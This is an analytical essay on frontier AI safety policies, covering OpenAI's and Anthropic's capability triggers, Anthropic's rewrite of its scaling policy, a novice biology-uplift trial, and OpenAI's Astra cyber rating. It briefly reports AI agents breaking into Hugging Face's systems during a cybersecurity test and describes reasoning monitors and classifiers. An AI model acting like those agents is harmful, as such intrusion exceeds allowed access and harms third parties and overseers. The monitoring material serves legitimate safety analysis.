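Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with tools such as a terminal. The company treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and calls the rating a precaution. OpenAI turned on classifiers that run at all times, monitored the model's reasoning, trained it to refuse dangerous requests and set up procedures for dealing with offenders.

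Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision much as Kaplan had. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports his view that nobody could be sure the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In remarks that *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reproduces, he also anticipated the objections that the biological risk is not real and that models only repeat what a search engine would find, so he evidently expected optimists to dispute the rating.

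In *Risky Business*, biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit NTI held up the early classification as a model for other developers. But a critic complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to meet its own "High" security standard. He also thought the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove such a claim.

OpenAI soon gave the thinking version of GPT-5 the same rating and justified it in nearly identical words in *GPT-5*. By early 2026, biological triggers usually fired on the "cannot rule out" standard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

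### The grey zone

Karnofsky calls the position these companies were in the "grey zone", where a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet make a compelling case that it is high. He once hoped this zone would be narrow, but he now thinks it may be vast and that developers could spend a long time in it. By his account, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that Opus 4 or its successors posed a high risk of this kind.

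The gap undermines the original design's assumption that there will be a point when a developer knows its own scaling is unsafe and others believe it. To invoke METR's escape clause, a developer has to declare its scaling unsafe. Karnofsky came to think it was a mistake to expect a single line that companies would cross early enough that serious harm could still be prevented, and late enough that a plea for global action would succeed.

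Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced a rewrite of the policy, describes the same difficulty as a "zone of ambiguity". The company had planned to treat reaching each threshold as a reason to protect its own models, and then as evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. It did protect its models, but it mostly failed to persuade others because it was itself uncertain whether the thresholds had been reached. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so those tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. Better studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results come in.

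### A trial in a real laboratory

One such study came close to the ideal experiment that Karnofsky had described in 2024 but thought impractical. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that used harmless materials to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers switched off.

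Participants received goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no instruction in the science. They had to find the method and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
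|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. With so few successes, it could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

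The researchers then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The clearest sign of help was in partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A larger share of the AI group also finished the cell culture task, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

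The trial gives some support to an optimistic view. It included the model for which Anthropic had raised its defences, without the classifiers, and novices using it did no better at completing the whole job. Specialists had expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not require.

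The result also makes the paper tests look like poor predictors. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. Ho and Berg had already asked, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, whether the tests behind the ASL-3 decision measured the danger they were supposed to.

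A pessimist can answer that the participants had about 156 hours each, four hours of training in using the models, and strict limits on outside help, whereas Karnofsky's hypothetical attacker has six months. Four successes among 77 people are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent, above Karnofsky's 10 percent mark for a "substantial" chance. Many participants used the models poorly, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Most importantly, the models date from mid-2025, and developers had replaced them with stronger ones before the paper appeared in February 2026.

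The trial's upper bound of 2.62 does not show that Opus 4 is safe, even though the figure is below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. Anthropic's limit applied to scores on written plans, whereas the trial's bound applies to success at a single laboratory task. No one had agreed beforehand what laboratory result would show that the trigger had or had not fired, so each side could interpret the numbers after seeing them.

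This is very probably the study Karnofsky meant when he wrote that even a "well-resourced" randomized trial had failed to settle the question. He didn't name it, and on February 24, six days after the paper's date, he called its results forthcoming. But that same day Anthropic linked to the paper by Hong and colleagues as the laboratory trial it had supported, and the researchers thank four Anthropic employees for help with the trial's design and operation.

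### Pressure on the people who judge

In the grey zone the verdict depends on judgement, and the developer has an interest in the outcome. The signing model gives a rough measure of that interest. The developer with b = 20 loses 80 if it complies, 30 if it openly reneges, and nothing if its staff conclude that the trigger has not fired. That conclusion is therefore worth 30 to the company. A stricter commitment gives the company more reason to obey the result and also more reason to influence it. Raising the penalty for reneging to 200 would make the developer comply with a clear trigger, but it would also make a negative finding worth 80.

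Karnofsky has said that at Anthropic he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not reached the next capability thresholds and that safeguards were on track. These thresholds covered more advanced weapons capabilities and automated AI research, and the old policy implied that reaching them would require the company to halt or slow its work unilaterally. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have done the company extreme damage and, in his view, brought little benefit to the public. He added that he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

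The employee's admission that his company's risk assessments were under strain is easier to believe than his claim that no call was unreasonable. He had little to gain from the admission, although it did support his case for rewriting the policy. The claim is his own judgement of decisions he took part in, and outsiders cannot verify it. Both statements can be true. Pressure can do harm without producing a false finding, because a company may ask for one more test, or spend longer on the evidence that favours it, even when everyone acts in good faith.

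The contrast with ASL-3 fits the theory. In that case, Anthropic judged that it could afford the response, had prepared for it, and decided a doubtful case against its own immediate interest. It later described the cost as reasonable. The laboratory trial shows how many formal safeguards it takes to protect a judgement from the bias of people who care about the result. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and kept the assessors from knowing which participants had used AI. Even so, they relaxed the success criterion for the virus task after the work had ended, though before they knew which group the change would favour. A developer that decides on a release date and a safety rating in the same month has much less protection against bias.

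### Whether acting early keeps the agreement

A precautionary trigger can preserve agreement because it is easier to agree that it has been met. After the hypothetical test above, the optimist put the chance that the model was dangerous at 4 percent and the pessimist put it at 66 percent. They would disagree about whether the model is probably dangerous, but if the commitment takes effect whenever the chance is above 1 percent, both must concede that it has taken effect. Anthropic and OpenAI were able to add safeguards in 2025 without first settling the argument about biological risk, and staff who doubted the danger only had to admit that they couldn't rule it out.

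The disadvantage is that the safeguards remove some of the evidence that would show whether they were necessary. If no attack follows, the optimist can call the trigger a false alarm, while the pessimist can say that the classifiers worked or that nobody happened to try. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues then gives optimists something concrete to cite. Karnofsky feared that a company that halted unilaterally on evidence of this quality would mostly seem to be crying wolf.

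How much this matters depends on the price. The previous calculations took the trigger as certain once it had fired, so that a developer with b = 500 would comply at a cost of 100 without hesitation. If the capability has only a chance q of being there, the expected benefit shrinks to 500q, and with a penalty of 30 the developer complies only if

500q + 30 ≥ 100,

or q is at least 14 percent. The optimist at 4 percent would now renege, although it takes the danger as seriously as the pessimist at 66 percent, who would comply. In the grey zone, then, the firing of the trigger does not settle the old disagreement about probability. Had the safeguards cost 40, both would have adopted them.

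In 2025 the companies responded with classifiers and tighter security, so they could treat a doubtful trigger as a real one without giving up much. In a precautionary pause, the optimist would have to stop work over a danger it thinks has a 4 percent chance of being real.

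## Changing the terms as the trigger comes near

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI added in 2025 required relatively little of them. The higher thresholds in Anthropic's policy required security that the company did not expect to have in time, so reaching one would probably have meant stopping work. A developer in that position can wait to see whether the trigger fires, or it can rewrite the promise beforehand, while still complying with it. Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026, and in November it announced that it had reached one of the higher thresholds.

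### Edits before the rewrite

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it did so three times before the rewrite. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for each edit.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, removed several details that had made the first policy look strict. Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin, which Karnofsky had cited only a month earlier, because it thought the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Under the new text, that ability would prompt only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it had not explicitly designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold margin.

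In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it reached the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had relied on a promise of this kind in 2023 when critics said the policy had no real stopping condition. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The withdrawal was partly a formality, because Anthropic had by then described some of the higher thresholds in words.

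Anthropic edited its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights.

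That argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it at any time since October 2024, when it first specified which attackers the standard covered. It instead made the argument days before it had to declare that it met the standard. If the staff who thought the old wording covered skilled insiders were right, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before applying it.

### What version 3.0 changed

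The policy in force through 2025 was, in Anthropic's own description, a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 and removed that general commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new texts for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The main changes were these:

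| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic holds back any dangerous model until its safeguards are adequate | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| Help for novices seeking chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of the weights by states | Protection required at higher thresholds | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
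| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such threshold |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Stronger security required | Safety goals for Anthropic, and a "strong argument" for safety recommended for the industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

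Anthropic gave up promises about safeguards it had not yet built, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. The most important of these promises concerned Security Level 4, a RAND Corporation standard for keeping state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. The company still recommends that standard but says it cannot commit to it alone.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. A Risk Report has to cover models that the company uses only internally, as well as those it sells, and has to estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board. The Roadmap lists goals with dates. One was to find jailbreaks of the biological and chemical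 classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met that goal on October 6, almost three months early. But the company calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and does not promise to delay a model if it misses one.

On February 10, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do an entry-level researcher's job, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out this ability with confidence. Only two weeks later, it removed the threshold for that ability in the rewrite. However, Anthropic had already chosen to write a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6 without waiting to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. That report did much of what the threshold would have required, though the old text would have made it mandatory once the threshold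 was crossed.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the redesign. He had pushed for it since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and he took significant responsibility for the result. His main concern was two future thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky did not think current models posed a high risk, and he said that bad news about regulation, which he considered old, had not prompted the change.

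People at the company generally understood the old policy to require that, by then, state-backed attackers could not steal the company's models. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He pointed out that RAND considers its highest security level impossible at present and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

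He also argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would not make the world safer. Some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, and it would probably help them raise money and recruit. Governments would not take it as a warning while the evidence remained in the grey zone. He thought a developer that is winning the race can more credibly propose that everyone slow down. He had a private list of circumstances that might justify a lone pause, but he did not trust himself to define them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

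Other reasons concerned the policy's effect on staff. ASL-3 had given them a hard but reachable target. At the next level, they had to choose between long shots and gradual improvements, and hope that regulation or slow AI progress would relieve them of the deadline. Karnofsky concluded that a commitment motivates people best when its goal is ambitious but achievable. He also feared that burdensome rules with modest benefits would lead staff to satisfy only the letter of the policy and would turn people against safety work generally.

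Anthropic could have kept the old text and used its escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky thought that would be worse, because rivals would learn that a company can scrap its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient without anyone reacting.

He also explained why he had backed the unachievable terms. He and METR had derived them from an abstract view of what would make the risk low. He assumed that companies would push back on anything they couldn't do, and he thought some goals might turn out to be feasible. But he already believed that nobody could protect model weights from states if powerful AI came very soon. Even for goals like that, he thought it was good to start with a consensus that they were desirable and "figure something out" later if AI came quickly and there was still no regulation.

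For this part of the policy, the agreement postponed the dispute, and one of its architects knew that it might. People could agree that security against states was desirable without agreeing that a company should stop if it couldn't provide that security.

### Expecting the trigger and still wanting out

In the signing model, the party most likely to renege was an optimist who saw little value in the safeguards and never expected to have to adopt them. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, wanted different terms partly because they expected the thresholds to be reached soon, and neither Karnofsky nor the company argued that the capabilities would not arrive.

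The model can accommodate this case if the required response costs more. The developer with b = 500 readily complied at a cost of 100. If the response is instead a pause of several years that costs 1,000, complying leaves the developer 500 worse off. That is far more than the penalty of 30 for reneging, so it would renege despite taking the danger seriously. Signing was still worthwhile when the developer put the chance of the trigger firing at 2 percent. Once its forecast rises to 50 percent, the expected penalty of 15 outweighs the benefit of 3, and the developer wants out.

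Rivals can lower b. Setting b at 500 assumes that the response prevents the harm, but one company's response prevents much less if several others would soon release equally dangerous models. If b is 50 for a developer acting alone, even a response that costs only 100 leaves it 50 worse off, so it reneges. Cost and competition could each explain the withdrawal, and Karnofsky cited both.

A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic did not want to lose money, and a company with that motive would also say that a lone pause helps nobody. Karnofsky has a financial interest in the company through his marriage, which is a reason for caution about his account. The public record cannot show which motive was at work, since both lead to the same action. Either way, the commitment failed over how much Anthropic would lose by pausing and who else would pause, not over doubt about the trigger, since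 both sides had come to agree on the forecast.

### Whether a revisable promise is a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thought the company should never have published it and should be held accountable for breaking a promise. He said its employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some also said they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers.

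In a public 2023 exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this must not have read the policy. Habryka considered such replies routine and thought Anthropic gained a great deal from them, because they made working there more acceptable to people who worried about AI. Others complained that people had made career decisions based on the policy, and some recalled an earlier understanding, also now abandoned, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

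Hubinger answered that he had only said where the lines were, and had never claimed they would not move. Karnofsky had expected the first version of a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He also disputed that Anthropic could revise its policy at will, saying this revision had taken a year of hard work. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026.

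The defenders are right that the policy always allowed revision. But when somebody asks whether a company will stop under certain conditions, it is misleading to describe the conditions without mentioning that the company can change them. Habryka argued that the condition that mattered most was whether Anthropic's leaders would want to pause when the time came. The policy did not state that condition, and a commitment is supposed to make it irrelevant.

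The right to revise adds a second condition for compliance. A developer will now comply only if its net cost is no more than R and no more than V, the cost of rewriting the promise, in work and in lost trust. If safeguards cost 100 and V is 10, the developer keeps its promise only if b is at least 90, up from 70 when its only alternative was to renege. V is probably smaller than R because a company that rewrites its policy before the trigger fires can avoid being seen to violate it. Karnofsky's year of effort shows that V was above zero at Anthropic, and he wanted it to be somewhat lower next time.

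One commenter objected that Anthropic had judged the pause at the wrong moment. A threat of nuclear retaliation works only if the enemy believes it will be carried out even when retaliating no longer helps anyone. A firm promise to pause might likewise have discouraged rivals from racing, though the commenter was not sure it would have. Karnofsky's reply, in effect, is that the comparison fails if some rivals would welcome the pause, since the promise would not deter them.

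Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment nobody would follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They valued the new reports, particularly for models used only inside the company.

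But they have substantial reservations. Dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks, since a report of high risk will cause less alarm than a pause would. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. It could have promised minimum spending on safety, or board approval for very capable models, without giving up much. They also fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the retreat without the added openness.

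Openly abandoning a commitment has some value, because outsiders who know that a company will not pause can look for protection elsewhere. If they wrongly trust its promise, they may think they don't need any. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old terms, but still held that it had broken its promises. The argument was still going in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his complaints about the company, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

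### Escape clauses and the burden of proof

Anthropic had already widened its escape clause before the rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. Anthropic would still have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the United States government to act.

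OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar section on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others already impose. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with the relevant capability and without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards below each other's, provided that each can see what the other is doing.

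These clauses start from a high standard and permit a developer to lower it. Anthropic's version 3.0 starts from a lower standard and obliges the company to raise it in certain situations. The current text, in Anthropic's appendix on competitors, gives three:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
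- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then match their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary to do so.
- A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

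The reversal matters most when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Such a developer had to keep its safeguards under the old text but has no obligation to delay under the new one. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. Karnofsky wrote that a company can hardly know the state of its competitors' safeguards, and gave this as a reason to keep such promises modest.

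The first two situations also leave a gap between them. Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. That seems the most likely state of the industry. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading American developers as often only a few months apart. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause anyway, and it says it would strongly consider doing so.

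### Promises that depend on everybody

Sixteen companies jointly signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the model's risks below that level. The signers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.

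Karnofsky complained about acting alone, although many of the relevant rivals had promised in the Seoul text to stop under broadly similar conditions. None of those promises depended on the others being kept. Each company wrote its own thresholds and judged its own models, and the text gave no signer a way to check on the others or penalise them. By March 2026 Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic. The agreement probably helped to produce those documents, but it did not give Anthropic enough confidence in its rivals to keep the promise to pause.

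Making each promise conditional on the rest would protect a signer from stopping alone, but it would also make the whole arrangement fragile. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each of which will comply with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

A developer that complies only if all its rivals do would therefore comply about 59 percent of the time, even though each rival is quite reliable. If the rivals adopt the same rule and reason the same way, each also has about a 59 percent chance of complying. The chance that all five rivals comply is then about 7 percent, and another round of the same reasoning brings it close to zero. To be 90 percent sure that all five will comply, the developer would need each to be about 98 percent reliable.

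The calculation is pessimistic because it treats the companies' decisions as independent and requires all five to comply. The companies face the same governments and read the same news, so their decisions are probably correlated. If all five always acted alike, the chance of full compliance would stay at 90 percent. A clause that tolerated one defector would also be much more likely to hold, because the chance that at least four of the five comply is 92 percent even if they decide independently.

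Tolerating a defector is reasonable when the harm grows with the number of careless companies, but less so when a single one can cause the catastrophe or take the lead while the rest wait. That may be why Anthropic's second situation refers to every competitor with a sufficiently capable model. Karnofsky believed that at least some companies near the frontier would exploit a pause. If he is right about even one of the five companies, the chance that all five will comply is close to zero, however reliable the other four are.

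### The trigger fires under the new terms

Anthropic kept adjusting the threshold for automated AI research after February. The company first described it as compressing two years of progress into one. In April it explained that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold requires two years' worth of growth, or about 81-fold, in one year. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed, since the aim was to detect self-reinforcing AI research. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

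The July edit made the trigger somewhat harder to meet, but on November 2 Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it might reach the threshold imminently. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, reports that in the same filing the company raised the possibility of rewriting the policy again and admitted that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. Three days later METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

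On November 10, Anthropic filed another amendment saying it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But the promises about delays and mandatory outside review apply to a model that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether they had taken effect.

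Anthropic therefore declared a trigger met on the basis of a forecast, less than nine months after it had removed the pause attached to that trigger. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be candid once the consequences were less drastic. In the signing model, a less drastic response makes a negative finding less valuable. But other motives could also explain the declaration, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows, and a claim to be close to self-improving AI may attract investors.

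Anthropic then did more than the new terms clearly required. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and that no incident had prompted the delay. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry had to slow down.

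The delay is some evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never again give up time for safety. It is weaker evidence about commitments, because the company chose the length after it had seen the cost and the state of the competition. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading companies are only months apart, but Karnofsky estimates that the old terms could have required years of delay.

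## What OpenAI did when its highest threshold was met

Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause when it declared the relevant threshold met. OpenAI left its promise in place, and in August 2026 it had to decide what the promise required. Its Preparedness Framework called for halting development of any model with "Critical" capability, the highest rating. On August 7, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It began releasing Astra on September 3.

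### The promise in 2023 and in 2025

Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and then graded it again with safeguards taken into account. It could develop a model further only if the second grade was high or lower. To continue developing a model first graded critical, OpenAI therefore had to apply safeguards and conclude that they had reduced the risk to high or lower.

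In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) called the framework "a living document", and two months later it replaced it with a second version. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

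If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI could therefore resume development once it had written down what the safeguards have to do, before it had built them, applied them to all the work that needs them, or tested whether they work. This is a much weaker rule than one that requires safeguards to be in place and tested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual industry commitment as a halt if dangerous capabilities emerge before a developer can put mitigations in place. That is stricter than OpenAI's clause, but it doesn't require proof that the mitigations work either.

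A company can also write a specification before the model exists. If OpenAI had published a Critical standard in 2025, the halt clause would never have applied to Astra. Defenders of conditional commitments want companies to prepare early, but this clause rewards only planning, which is the easy part of preparing.

The rest of the document partly offsets this weakness. OpenAI also promised that a Critical model would have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must therefore still protect the work after finishing the specification ends the halt. Together, the two provisions come fairly close to the 2023 rule, and in both versions the company judges its own compliance. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, its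 leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The advisory group may consider how much risk other developers' models already create, and it tries to recommend the measures that least disrupt work.

OpenAI had expected to revise the framework again before any model became Critical, but it did not. In May 2026 it published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. When a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI had therefore published guidance on High safeguards but had only promised to work out the Critical ones. Other developers have left similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' documents against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 percent. Scores were low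 partly because companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of naming them in advance.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure when Astra's test results came in. In July, some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from August 18, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

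On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

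By August 18, some Astra training met the new requirements and was going ahead, while a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In RL, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI's largest planned RL run had not yet resumed. The company also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but gave no date.

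OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Its September 1 post, *Path to Astra* (2026), confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The rollout began two days later. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

OpenAI therefore went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in 25 days. In biology, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence nine months after activating its stronger protections. The difference is probably that biological tests have to use harmless stand-ins, while researchers can give a model real software under controlled conditions and see whether it finds unknown flaws. Astra found such flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It also got a perfect score on one benchmark, but OpenAI did not fully trust the score because the model might have seen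 the problems in training, so it built a newer set to check the result.

An optimist could still object that a browser and an operating system are not the "many" critical systems the definition requires. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a finding that obliged it to do more work, and most of the dispute over Astra has been about the response rather than the rating.

### What the response cost

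OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the cost. The delays it specified were short. It paused RL training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, three weeks after the first announcement about Astra. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI uses automated detectors that watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If a serious alert arrives and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing power used to run models. Over a year, that would equal about ten weeks of the monitored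 work's computing, so this continuing overhead may burden the company more than the two-week pause did.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also affect customers, sometimes slowing or stopping legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that its restrictions would also keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses.

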